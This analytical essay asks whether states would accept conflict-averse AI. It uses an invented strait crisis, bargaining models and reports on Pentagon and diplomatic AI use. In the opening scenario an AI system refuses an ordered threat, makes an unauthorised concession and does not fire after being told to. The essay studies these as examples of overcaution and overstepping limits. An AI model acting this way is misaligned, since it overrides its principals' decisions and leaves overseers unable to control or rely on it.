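# Would governments accept AI that refuses threats or concedes to avoid war?

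## What does it mean for an AI to hold back on a state's behalf?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can give strategic advice, bargain with other parties and operate weapons, and some AI safety researchers want them to avoid conflict. Such a system might decline to make threats, or make concessions before a dispute turns violent. A government could see this behaviour as disloyal, especially if it relies on threats to protect itself, because a threat works only if the other side believes it. Whether governments would accept restrained systems depends on bargaining theory, how current models behave, and what states ask of the companies that supply them.

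An invented crisis helps separate the different meanings of restraint. Two states, Averna and Tolmar, face each other across a strait, and each claims the right to control shipping through it. Tolmar's patrol boats have begun to stop tankers bound for Averna. Averna's government has put an AI system in charge of its talks with Tolmar and of the armed drones that guard the tankers.

On Monday the Avernan foreign minister tells the system to warn Tolmar that the drones will fire on the next boat to board a tanker. The system declines and drafts a protest note instead, so the minister has the ambassador deliver the threat. By Wednesday warships from both sides are manoeuvring close together. The system has orders to insist that only Avernan pilots may guide ships through the strait, but it offers Tolmar joint pilotage to ease the tension, and Tolmar asks for further concessions. On Friday a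 Tolmari patrol boards another tanker. Under the threat, the drones should now fire, but the system does not order them to.

Monday's refusal harms Averna the least, because Averna loses only a few hours before turning to its ambassador. The harm would have been greater if no human could have reached Tolmar in time, or if Tolmar had learned that Averna's own negotiator would not deliver the message.

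Wednesday's offer gives up something Averna valued and will be hard to withdraw, because Tolmar will start the next round from joint pilotage. The concession may still be worth making to avoid a naval battle, but Averna also has to consider its reputation. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, gives the example of a state that refuses ever to negotiate with terrorists. That state may sacrifice some lives but save more over the long run. A state whose negotiator gives way under pressure may invite more pressure.

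Friday is harder to assess. By the time the patrol is aboard, the threat has already failed, and firing cannot undo the boarding, though it could start a war. Considering that day alone, holding fire may best serve Averna's interests, but it makes Averna's other threats, present and future, less credible. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda on preventing conflict between advanced AI systems, explains the difficulty with a simple game. One player makes a demand backed by a threat, and the other gives in or refuses. After a refusal, carrying out the threat would hurt the threatener and could no longer change the refusal. A target who foresees this expects the threatener to back down, and so refuses. Threateners can get round this by keeping their word over repeated disputes, or by making it impossible or very damaging for themselves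 to back down. If Tolmar knows in advance that the drones will stay where they are, the ambassador's message on Monday will do little to deter it.

### The terms of the dispute

Averna's government, in practice the officials who give the instructions, is the system's *principal*, the party an agent acts for. According to *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that bargain for private users, a principal gives the agent private information, a stake in the outcome and the authority to make binding agreements on its behalf. Negotiation benchmarks usually measure how often agents reach agreement and how much value the deals produce, but an agent can violate all its duties even if it closes every deal.

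*Loyalty* means acting on the principal's instructions and interests, which can conflict. On Friday the system disobeyed its instructions and perhaps served Averna's interests, at least for that day. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) raises the possibility of a legal presumption of disloyalty, which an AI agent would have to rebut by explaining how its actions promote the user's interests. Under such a rule, the system would have to explain to the foreign minister why joint pilotage was good for Averna.

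A *threat* is a declared intention to harm the other side unless it meets a demand. *Deterrence* is preventing an action by making the other side expect to lose more from it than it would gain, as in "board another tanker and the drones will fire." *Compellence* is using a threat to make an opponent do something or undo something it has already done, as in "withdraw the patrol boats or the drones will fire on them." A system could decline to make compellent threats and still deliver deterrent ones, so "declining to threaten" covers policies that differ considerably in how much they restrict the system. *Escalation* is a move to a more dangerous level of a dispute, either from words to force or from limited to greater force. Firing on the patrol would have been an escalation.

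A *commitment* is a step that removes one's option to back down later or attaches a penalty to it. Clifton illustrates it with Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If one driver visibly throws out the steering wheel, only the other can swerve. Both drivers have reason to do this as early as possible, but if both do it, they crash. Averna could make such a commitment by setting the drones to fire on any boarding party without consulting anyone, and letting Tolmar know.

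War over the strait would cost both states ships and lives, so there should be settlements that both prefer to fighting, such as shared tolls or a timetable for inspections. These settlements make up the *bargaining range*. Following the political scientist James Fearon, Clifton gives two main reasons why rational parties might still fight. They may be unable to trust each other to honour a settlement, or each may have private information about its own strength and an incentive to misrepresent it. Clifton thinks indivisible stakes are a less plausible cause, since the parties could agree on each side's odds of winning and hold a lottery with those odds instead of fighting.

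The parties' preferences also affect how wide the range is. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI with broad human-level abilities), Clifton observes that spite and a taste for risk shrink the range of outcomes a party prefers to conflict. An aversion to conflict should widen it. A system that gives more weight to the losses from war than its government does will accept settlements the government would reject.

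*Conflict-averse AI* tends to concede, or to refuse to make threats, more readily than its principal's instructions or interests call for. A system that talks a minister out of a bluff that was bound to fail does not count, because it is giving good advice. Hammond and colleagues point out that AI might avoid unnecessary escalation simply by making fewer errors of judgement than people do. *Uncompromising AI*, by contrast, makes, maintains and carries out whatever threats and demands its principal chooses.

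### Adviser, negotiator, executor

Averna gave one system several jobs that a more cautious government might separate. An AI adviser makes recommendations and leaves the decision to officials. It holds back by arguing against a threat or leaving it off the list of options. Officials can overrule the adviser, but they can correct an omission only if they notice it.

There is some evidence that people value this power to overrule. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) reports a multi-party bargaining experiment in which 44 per cent of participants preferred an AI adviser and 19 per cent preferred an AI delegate that acted for them, even though the delegate produced the largest gains. The preference may reflect a wish for control, and may also reflect doubt about the AI's competence, since the experimenters deliberately did not tell participants how well it performed. Officials in a crisis would have more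 to lose than the participants did, which could make them more determined to keep control or more willing to use a delegate with a better record.

A negotiator speaks for the principal and can bind it, so its restraint can become a concession before any official has approved it, as happened on Wednesday. An executor carries out decisions that somebody else has made, and it holds back by not acting. Human supervision of an executor can be limited. Hammond and colleagues recall that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British aircraft and killed both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system and chose to trust it. Averna's officials faced the opposite failure on Friday, when a system did not fire after they had told it to, and they may have had no more time to step in than the operators in Iraq did.

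### Contract terms and trained dispositions

The company that supplied Averna's system may have included a contract term forbidding customers to use the model to direct weapons. Such a term is called a *usage restriction*. Averna's lawyers can read it before they sign, negotiate it, or choose another supplier. The supplier has to enforce the term, because the model itself might direct weapons competently if asked.

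A *trained disposition* is a tendency built into the model itself, which affects how the model behaves whatever the contract permits. Developers can create one deliberately, or it can arise unintentionally from the human writing the model is trained on or the situations in which it is rewarded. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), who had language models play a repeated cooperation game over several generations, in which later agents could inherit successful strategies. Populations of Anthropic's Claude kept cooperating around 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Populations of OpenAI's GPT-4 started at around 70 per cent and declined, and those of Google's Gemini frequently fell below 60. A buyer would not have learned of this difference from any contract, although these models are long out of date and a cooperation game is very different from a naval crisis.

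Averna needs a different remedy for each source of refusal. The government knows about a usage restriction before the crisis starts, and the minister can ask the supplier for a waiver. But the government may discover a disposition only when the drones fail to fire, and a waiver won't remove it. The supplier would then have to retrain the model, or Averna would have to replace it.

### Where the question comes from

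Designing AI to avoid conflict has its own research programme. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent extreme suffering from advanced AI, published Clifton's agenda in January 2020. That December, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) gave the name Cooperative AI to research on equipping machines to cooperate and to foster cooperation. Clifton focused on "transformative" systems, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Such systems might be much better than people at making binding commitments, which could help them keep treaties and could also make their threats more believable.

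Clifton comes close to the problem of the unwilling principal in two passages. AI agents or their human overseers may want to commit early to carrying out threats, because doing so improves their bargaining position. Peaceful bargaining methods may also go unused when human overseers dictate how their systems bargain, because the overseers will not necessarily bargain rationally. Clifton proposes looking for peaceful strategies that rational parties would prefer to violent ones. If such strategies are found, a rational principal could not object that holding back requires a sacrifice.

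Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) define the problem more narrowly in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* They ask when technical work on conflict would add anything to building systems that try to do what their overseers want. The introduction, on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website, focuses on "unendorsed" conflict, which arises from decisions that none of the human principals would endorse after proper reflection. It sets aside problems that are purely about human motives, such as overseers who order a clearly unjustified conflict. They add that Cooperative AI aims to help agents cooperate more effectively while holding their preferences fixed, not to make them prosocial.

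Under these definitions, much of the strait crisis falls outside the programme. If Averna's ministers want to threaten Tolmar, and would still want to after reflection, their disagreement with the system is about a risk of war that they endorse.

The most direct remark about such principals is in Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda*, which the Center on Long-Term Risk dates to June 2024. Taylor lists tendencies that could draw AI systems into catastrophic conflict, including making large threats, escalating, and punishing wrongdoers heavily. Taylor writes that an operator who approves of such a tendency, and whose system faithfully does what the operator wants, would "likely be reluctant" to adopt technical measures that suppress it. This point takes up one sentence and concerns operators in general, not states specifically. Taylor also considers deterrence desirable and tells researchers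 to distinguish it from excessive punishment.

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026) treats the principal's losses as a design problem. An attempt to reduce conflict can backfire if it leads one party to demand less, because that party becomes easier to exploit. DiGiovanni therefore looks for methods that limit the damage when bargaining fails without changing either side's demands. Hammond and colleagues write that the selfish incentives that drive conflicts may also lead actors to adopt AI to gain an advantage over their competitors.

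These remarks concern principals of every kind. Applied to states, they yield an argument in three steps:

1. Conflict aversion can cost the principal. A system that declines threats, concedes early or leaves a threat unexecuted may give up what a tougher system would have secured, and opponents who know its disposition can exploit it.
2. Governments bear the largest stakes and face no court above them. A company whose negotiator gives too much away loses money, and it can ask a court to enforce its remaining rights. A state may lose territory or lives, and it has to rely largely on its own threats to protect what it has.
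3. Governments will therefore reject conflict-averse AI first, sooner and more firmly than companies or private users will.

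## Do governments use AI for negotiation, crises or deterrence yet?

In the cases on public record in late 2026, governments use AI to look for targets, draft plans and help diplomats prepare for talks, while officials make the decisions. These systems have less power than Averna's, which could make concessions in its government's name and decide whether to fire. Most of the detail comes from the United States, whose forces relied on AI in a war with Iran.

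### Advice in the Iran war

The United States began its campaign, Operation Epic Fury, on 28 February 2026. Its forces used the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources and helps military staff find targets. Cameron Stanley, the head of the Pentagon's AI office, told Congress in May that Maven and a related data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). The time needed to coordinate targeting in the region fell from weeks to hours. Maven had more than 50,000 users, from troops in the field to the President.

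The military also reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said in a video in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." At a Pentagon briefing in April, he described humans as "always in the loop," according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*.

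Cooper's assurance is about who gives the final approval, but an officer can approve a target without closely checking how the software found it or what it left out. The pace of the campaign makes this a fair worry. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which works out to about one every 86 seconds. However, many officers were working at once, and planners had probably chosen much of the list before the war, so the rate is not a measure of how long anyone spent on a single target.

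AI also helps to write war plans, where there is more time for checking. In the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*, a Pentagon official said the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used generative AI to write operations orders for US Southern Command, which covers most of Latin America. The work took about six weeks instead of the usual nine to 12 months.

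### The Pentagon's projects for crises and deterrence

Some of the Pentagon's plans go beyond finding targets. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered seven "pace-setting projects" in a January 2026 memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department). Each project must have one accountable leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration within six months. He also ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts and told them to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

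Agent Network is the project closest to command in a crisis. The January memorandum describes it as decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution." The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. The Pentagon launched Agent Network in June with its Pacific, Southern and European commands, using software from Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra. AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The product does less than the memorandum's wording suggests. According to the US Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, it "does not autonomously select or strike targets," and commanders make every decision.

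It is less certain whether officials can supervise so many agents. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) cites a defence intelligence security official from outside the project who thought it would be nearly impossible to govern all the agents that military offices are now building. Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network* passes on a report in which an unnamed Pentagon source claimed that military and civilian staff created more than 100,000 agents in the five weeks after one Google tool became available. These agents do jobs such as analysing images and drafting reports, so few are likely to have any part in a decision to use force.

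Project Grant is the one that deals directly with deterrence. It aims to move deterrence "from static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results." A static posture might be a fleet that stays in the same waters year after year. The Pentagon's public descriptions do not explain "dynamic pressure," but it could plausibly mean that software would track how an adversary reacts to each exercise, deployment or sanction, and help officials choose the next one. Stanley adds that the project breaks down legal barriers between military and intelligence data, and that Indo-Pacific Command, whose area includes China, is one of its leaders. If this reading of "dynamic pressure" is right, an AI would advise officials on when to press an opponent and when to ease off, and a conflict-averse model would tend to advise easing off too often.

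Stanley describes Ender's Foundry, a simulation project, as an environment for developing new tactics and improving how people and machines work together, using data from live exercises.

Progress on Project Grant and Ender's Foundry is hard to judge. In May, Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had rolled out another of the seven projects, GenAI.mil, which gives staff access to commercial AI models. Agent Network followed in June. There seems to be no public launch notice for Project Grant or Ender's Foundry, and Potomac Officers Club's August round-up describes only their aims. Both may still have met the July deadline, since the memorandum asked for a demonstration by military users but did not require it to be public. The Pentagon has since become less open about this work. In November it renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office,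 and the redesigned website no longer gives basic details of the office's priorities and structure, according to Vincent's *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026).

### Wargames

The US Air Force's WarMatrix system uses AI to speed up wargames and the analysis of their results. Air Combat Command says human judgement is central to planning and umpiring the games. The software company Code Metal won an $80 million contract to modernise WarMatrix and add more AI. Fore (2026), in *Code Metal lands $80 million Pentagon deal to modernize military wargaming*, reports that analyses that once took months should take days. Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament*, reports that Marines and other service members were due to play against an AI-controlled adversary in games with drone swarms and carrier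 strike groups.

The way a simulated opponent behaves can affect real policy. Suppose Averna had rehearsed its crisis against a model playing Tolmar. If the model gave way whenever Averna threatened it, Averna's planners would trust threats too much. If the model answered every slight with force, they might be too afraid to make a threat that would have worked. In the first case, the model's tendency to concede would make the real government more aggressive, which is the opposite of what the model's designers would have wanted.

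Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame that uses language models should inform planning or crisis response without a safety case, a documented argument for its safety that others can audit. Language models can play both the participants and the umpire who decides what happens to them, so a model's wording can determine both what an actor tries and whether it succeeds. Matlin lists escalation through the umpire's rulings among the possible failures. The paper does not report that any particular military game has gone wrong, and Matlin still supports using wargames to test AI systems that influence decisions.

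### Preparing for talks

Russia provides the clearest example of AI in a state's bargaining. In November 2026, Kirill Dmitriev, President Putin's envoy for economic cooperation with other countries, described how a user can ask an AI to draft what a diplomatic agreement might look like, then ask how to make the draft reflect Russia's position more fully and address its concerns. APN's *Искусственный интеллект помогает формулировать российскую позицию в дипломатических переговорах* (2026), a Russian news report, quotes him but says it is unclear whether he meant a Russian model. He had recently spoken of discussing Russia with Grok, an American model.

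The second request is a simple remedy for a model that leans towards compromise, because it lets the user push the draft back towards the principal's interests before the other side sees it. The remedy depends on the user knowing those interests well enough to see what the draft gives away, and on the model following the request fully. Dmitriev's remarks do not identify any agreement that Russia negotiated in this way.

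American diplomats use AI widely, mostly for office work. The State Department's chatbot has reached 62,000 employees, who report saving an average of two hours a week, according to the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal body that pays for government IT projects. The department also plans to introduce AI agents for administration, crisis response and the oversight of foreign aid, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. A more specialised tool, which won a 2025 contest at the department's training centre, draws on interviews with former diplomats and published State Department records to give negotiating advice and help users anticipate how the other side will respond. It is still in testing, according to the page that presents it, ADST's *Negot[AI]tor*.

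*AI-Powered Diplomacy* (2025), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, describes diplomatic uses of AI that include drafting speeches, analysing video of UN Security Council debates and spotting early signs of conflict. It also says that AI can simulate negotiations, and that it will probably remain a tool in diplomats' hands in the short term.

The same centre is developing negotiation tools in a project called MOVE 37, which its staff presented in India in February 2026. Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026) summarises the session. The planned tools would research a dispute, track each party's position, let negotiators try out strategies and transcribe talks as they happen. Charlie Posniak, one of the researchers, named some unsolved problems: parties change their strategies over time and deliberately misrepresent their intentions, and success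 is hard to define when many parties are involved. The last problem matters here because a tool that counts any agreement as a success will favour concessions.

The speakers agreed that humans should keep authority over negotiations, but they differed on how competitive the tools should be. Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, wanted AI to help people understand each other, not tools designed to beat the other negotiator. Michael McQuade, who runs the programme, expected AI to give negotiators "competitive leverage." A foreign ministry buying such a tool would probably find McQuade's version easier to justify to its own government.

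Several proposals would give AI a larger role in negotiations. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Diplomacy in the Age of AI Agents* suggests that diplomats test draft texts on simulated delegations trained on countries' past positions and votes. In Michigan Public's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* (2025), Andrew Moore of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, imagines AI systems starting a negotiation and humans settling the final pieces. The humans would then have to work from any concession the AI had already made, such as Averna's offer of joint pilotage.

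None of these cases involves an AI making an offer or a threat that binds a state. Such cases may exist in secret, and a government that had given an AI that authority might not want its opponents to know. Most of the examples are American. China's diplomats and armed forces may have similar or more ambitious tools, and the American examples don't show how much authority Beijing would give them.

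### Weapons that act on orders

Governments are adopting AI that carries out actions more slowly than AI that gives advice, at least in public. Swarm Forge, another of the pace-setting projects, tests drone swarms that Stanley calls semi-autonomous. In January, troops in Florida sent four drones, some carrying explosives, at a column of inflatable tanks. The Pentagon chose 25 companies for another demonstration, scheduled for June, according to Potomac Officers Club.

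Hegseth has since proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. It is due to reach its first operational stage by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), but a new command of this kind needs authority from Congress. Its approved mission is to build and sustain affordable unmanned forces on a large scale. The mission doesn't specify how much the drones will decide for themselves, so it is unclear whether one could ever hold its fire as Averna's did.

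### What a reluctant adviser could change

For now, conflict aversion would mostly affect advice and plans. If Averna had used its system only as an adviser, Monday's refusal would have left a gap in a briefing paper, which the minister could have filled in. The joint pilotage offer would have been a suggestion for officials to accept or reject.

But officials could easily miss the gap. A commander who receives a tidy set of options within seconds has little reason to ask whether a harsher one is missing. Staff could explicitly ask for harsher options, much as Dmitriev asks for a more Russian draft, or put the same question to a second model and compare the answers. Both checks take time, though, and saving time is the main attraction of these systems.

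Open refusal is easier to spot, but it can come at a bad moment. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) recounts how Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described this fear after US forces had captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Anthropic had asked Palantir whether the operation used its AI, and Michael wondered what would happen if "some refusal happened for the next fight" and left American troops at risk. The refusal he described was hypothetical, and the AI had no authority to fire or negotiate. But forces that have come to rely on an AI adviser may not be able to replace its work in the middle of an operation, even though they still make every decision themselves.

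## Why might a state want a negotiator tougher than itself?

A state can sometimes get a better settlement by sending a negotiator that minds war less than the state does, because the opponent has to offer more to avoid a fight. By the same reasoning, a negotiator that minds war more than its government gives away things the government could have kept. This is the main theoretical reason to expect governments to reject conflict-averse AI. But the argument depends on what the opponent knows about the negotiator, whether the government can take back control, and what kind of negotiator the opponent sends.

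### Settlements that both sides prefer to war

The bargaining range exists because fighting destroys lives and resources. Fearon (1995) therefore argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that one side's expectation of profit is not enough to explain a war. The explanation must also show what stopped the two sides from making a deal they both preferred.

Fearon treats war as a costly lottery. Suppose Averna and Tolmar are dividing the toll revenue from their strait, which totals 1. If they fight, the winner takes everything. Averna would win with probability 0.6, and the war would cost each state the equivalent of 0.1. Averna expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting, so it accepts any share above 0.5. Tolmar expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so it will let Averna have up to 0.7. The bargaining range for Averna's share therefore runs from 0.5 to 0.7, and any split inside it leaves both states better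 off than a war would.

More generally, if Averna wins with probability *p* and war costs the two states *a* and *b*, the range runs from *p* − *a* to *p* + *b*, so its width is *a* + *b*. Fearon measures these costs relative to the value of what the states are fighting over. A thousand deaths would be a large cost in a dispute about tolls but a small one in a dispute about national survival.

The result holds only if there is a true probability of victory, neither side has a taste for gambling, and the states can divide what they are arguing about. Fearon, like Clifton, doubts that indivisible stakes cause many wars, because states can pay each other or bring other issues into the deal. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, for example. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that states fight over apparently indivisible stakes because they cannot commit themselves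 to a settlement.

### What the agent's attitude to war is worth

How the two states bargain determines where in the range they settle. Suppose Tolmar makes a final offer, and Averna must accept it or fight. If Averna's ministers reply for themselves, Tolmar offers them 0.5, or slightly more, and they accept.

Suppose the ministers hand the decision to an agent, which can accept the offer or start the war. Tolmar then needs to consider only what the agent will accept, not what war would cost Averna. An agent that acts as though war would cost 0.3 will accept 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, so Tolmar offers 0.3, which is less than the 0.5 Averna could have expected from fighting. An agent that attaches no cost to war will accept nothing below 0.6, so Tolmar offers 0.6, which is still below its limit.

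The table shows what Averna gets from different agents when Tolmar's side bargains according to Tolmar's real costs. The second-to-last column assumes Tolmar makes the final offer, and the last column assumes the two sides settle halfway between their limits.

| How Averna's agent values war itself | Lowest share it accepts | Averna's share after Tolmar's final offer | Averna's share if they meet halfway |
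|---|---|---|---|
| A cost of 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| A cost of 0.1, as Averna does | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| No cost | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| A gain of 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| A gain of 0.2 | 0.8 | War, worth 0.5 | War, worth 0.5 |

Conflict aversion hurts a state most when its opponent makes the final offer. If the two sides meet halfway, the averse agent loses Averna 0.1 instead of 0.2. If Averna makes the final offer and knows Tolmar's limit, even a very averse agent can safely ask for 0.7. Averna would be in the worst position if Tolmar's boats already controlled the strait and Averna had to either accept that or shoot.

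Toughness helps only up to a point. Averna's best agent insists on the most Tolmar would concede to avoid war, and a slightly tougher one starts a war. To choose the right agent, Averna has to know what war would cost Tolmar. Suppose that cost is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.05, so the most Tolmar would concede is 0.7 or 0.65. An agent that insists on 0.7 gets it half the time and otherwise starts a war worth 0.5 to Averna, for an average of 0.6. Averna does better with an agent that insists on 0.65, because Tolmar would concede that much in either case.

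A reluctant agent can also protect a government from its own overconfidence. Fearon explains that conflicting estimates of the odds can leave no deal that both sides prefer to war. Suppose Averna's ministers put their chance of winning at 0.75, while Tolmar puts Averna's chance at 0.5. The ministers then demand at least 0.65, Tolmar offers at most 0.6, and they fight, although Averna's true chance is still 0.6. An agent that shared the ministers' estimate but put Averna's losses from war at 0.2 would settle for 0.55, which is better than the 0.5 that war is really worth to Averna. But the agent would be right only by accident, because the same aversion to war would lose Averna something whenever the ministers had judged the odds correctly.

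Overestimating the chance of winning can also make an agent tougher. An AI that overestimates Averna's chance by 0.1 makes the same minimum demand as one that estimates it correctly but ignores a war cost of 0.1. When the AI rejects a reasonable offer, neither Tolmar nor Averna's own ministers can easily tell which of these is the reason.

If both states send agents that act as though war brought them a gain of 0.1, Averna's agent demands at least 0.7 and Tolmar's demands at least 0.5. There is only 1 to divide, so no deal can satisfy both, and the states go to war. War leaves Averna with an expected 0.5 and Tolmar with 0.3, and destroys the 0.2 they could have shared. A tough agent helped Averna only because the other side was still unwilling to fight.

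### The advantage of being unable to retreat

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling explained why a negotiator might want to lose its freedom to concede. For any deal within the range both sides would accept, at least one side would accept worse terms rather than lose the deal, and the other side knows it. If a negotiator visibly cannot concede more, the opponent must choose between the negotiator's terms and no deal.

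Schelling's example is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe a buyer who merely refuses to go higher. But the buyer could make an enforceable bet with somebody else that forfeits $5,000 if the price exceeds $16,000. Any higher price would then cost the buyer more than the house is worth to him, so a seller who learns of the bet must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

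An agent can make a firm position credible in two ways. The principal may give the agent instructions that the other side can see and that nobody can change in time. Schelling describes a buyer's agent who may pay no more than $16,000 and whose board of directors cannot meet again for several months. American diplomats may be in a similar position if Congress has fixed their terms by law. Alternatively, the agent may have its own reasons to stand firm. An insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than the driver it insures, because it has to protect its reputation in future claims.

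Schelling (1980) developed the second idea in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. In one example, a player who moves second would always adapt to the opponent's choice. The opponent exploits this, and the player gets a payoff of 1. If the player instead irrevocably hands the decision to a third person whose interests favor the same move whatever the opponent does, the opponent has to adapt, and the player gets 5. Even after paying the third person 2 to create those interests, the player keeps 3. Schelling concludes that it may be "rational for a player to select irrational partners or agents."

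The same reasoning can turn the choice of negotiators into a game of chicken, in which each state wants the other to back down. In the next table, a faithful agent values war as its state does, and a tough agent acts as though war brought it a gain of 0.05. If there is a deal both agents would accept, they split the difference. Each cell lists Averna's result first.

| | Tolmar sends a faithful agent | Tolmar sends a tough agent |
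|---|---|---|
| Averna sends a faithful agent | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.525 and 0.475 |
| Averna sends a tough agent | 0.675 and 0.325 | War: 0.5 and 0.3 |

Averna does better with a tough agent if Tolmar sends a faithful one, but if Tolmar has already sent a tough agent, Averna does better with a faithful one (0.525 rather than 0.5). Each state therefore wants to be first to send a tough agent and to make sure the other knows it has.

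Governments have considered handing decisions to people tougher than themselves. In the chapter *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling describes proposals to give German troops direct control of nuclear weapons because they would be less reluctant than Americans to use them. Other proposals, raised in the 1964 presidential campaign, would have let American field commanders decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Schelling thought part of the motive was to replace civilian hesitancy with military boldness, or at least to make it look that way to the enemy.

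Schelling did not recommend that the United States cultivate a reputation for impulsiveness. A government that has to appear responsible in its foreign policy can hardly seem reckless forever, and a rich country should be able to find more reliable ways to make its threats believable. Schelling's argument gives states a reason to limit their own choices in some disputes, but not to hand every dispute to the most aggressive agent they can find.

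### Why peaceful citizens might choose a hawk

Jackson and Morelli, in *Political Bias and War* (2007), ask what kind of leader a country's citizens should want. They define a leader's "political bias" as the leader's share of the gains from war divided by the leader's share of the losses. A leader with a bias of 1 weighs war as the country as a whole does, while one with a bias of 3 gives the gains three times as much weight relative to the losses. Some leaders are biased for personal reasons, but citizens may also deliberately choose a biased leader.

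In one of their examples, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an equal chance of winning a war. War destroys a tenth of each country's wealth, and the winner also takes 40 per cent of what the loser started with, so each country can expect to have 90 on average after a war. If both choose leaders with a bias of 1, they stay at peace and keep 100 each. If only one chooses a leader with a bias of 3, the other pays it 10 to avoid an attack, leaving them with 110 and 90 respectively. If both choose leaders with a bias of 3, no payment can prevent war.

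Jackson and Morelli compare this to a hawk-dove game, another name for chicken, in which one country picks the hawk and the other does not. That outcome is fragile in their example. The country that pays is left with 90, exactly what it could expect from fighting, because the hawk has taken everything it would save by keeping the peace. It would therefore lose nothing on average by choosing a hawk as well. They also find equilibria in which both countries choose extreme hawks and fight, but they consider these less reasonable than the peaceful ones.

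In every peaceful equilibrium they find, at least one of the two countries has a leader keener on war than its citizens, and neither has a leader more reluctant than its citizens. By this reasoning, a state might accept an AI negotiator that shared its view of war, but it would have no reason to choose one more averse to war than itself.

A hawkish leader's only advantage is the ability to extract payments or other concessions. If countries could not make concessions, the leader would decide only whether to fight, and citizens would want a leader who decided as they would. Similarly, a government might want a very tough AI system to negotiate over tolls and another that decides as the government would to judge whether a war was worth fighting, though Averna gave both jobs to one system.

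Jackson and Morelli also show how a sensible choice of hawk can lead to war. In another example, the country that chooses its leader first does not know whether the winner of a war will take 40 or 60 per cent of the loser's wealth. A leader with a bias of 3 extracts a payment of 10 if the figure is 40 per cent, but goes to war if it is 60. A leader with a bias of 2 always keeps the peace and extracts either 5 or 10.

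With these numbers, the first country should choose the tougher leader if it is more than 80 per cent sure that the figure will be 40. It would then be accepting up to a one-in-five risk of war to get a larger payment.

*Bargaining with a biased autocrat* later extended the model to leaders who stay in office for a long time. Even then, a country that can select its leader always selects one biased towards war, and war sometimes breaks out only after a long delay. Early success with a tough negotiator would therefore be weak evidence that the negotiator was safe.

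### When both sides tie their hands

Schelling saw that if both sides commit to their demands, they may fail to reach a deal. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, he imagines two people bargaining by letter, each able to make an offer final by signing it. Neither knows what the other has signed until the post arrives, so both may sign incompatible demands, in which case there is no sale.

The economist Vincent Crawford modeled this problem formally in 1982. Each side chooses whether to commit itself to a demand, and learns only afterwards how much it would lose by backing down. Each may gamble that it will turn out to have a lot to lose and its opponent only a little. Jackson and Morelli note that bargaining in this kind of model can fail because of excessive commitments, whereas in their own model it fails because countries choose overly aggressive agents.

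A simpler version shows how strong the temptation is. Suppose each side has a device that, when used, has a 50% chance of binding it to demand the whole bargaining range. If only one side is bound, it gets the whole range. If neither is bound, they split the range evenly, and if both are, they fight. When Tolmar uses its device, Averna gets an average of a quarter of the range if it doesn't use its own and three-eighths if it does. Averna also gains by using its device when Tolmar does not. The same is true for Tolmar, so both sides use their devices, and they fight one time in four.

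When both sides use commitment devices, more reliable devices make war more likely. If each works with probability *q*, war follows with probability *q*², so devices that work 90 per cent of the time lead to war 81 per cent of the time. This changes if the devices never fail, because a side facing a certain commitment gains nothing by making its own. If making a commitment has even a small downside, one side may then give way completely. But if neither side knows which will give way, the risk of conflict is still high. AI that made commitments more dependable without making them perfect could therefore make war more likely.

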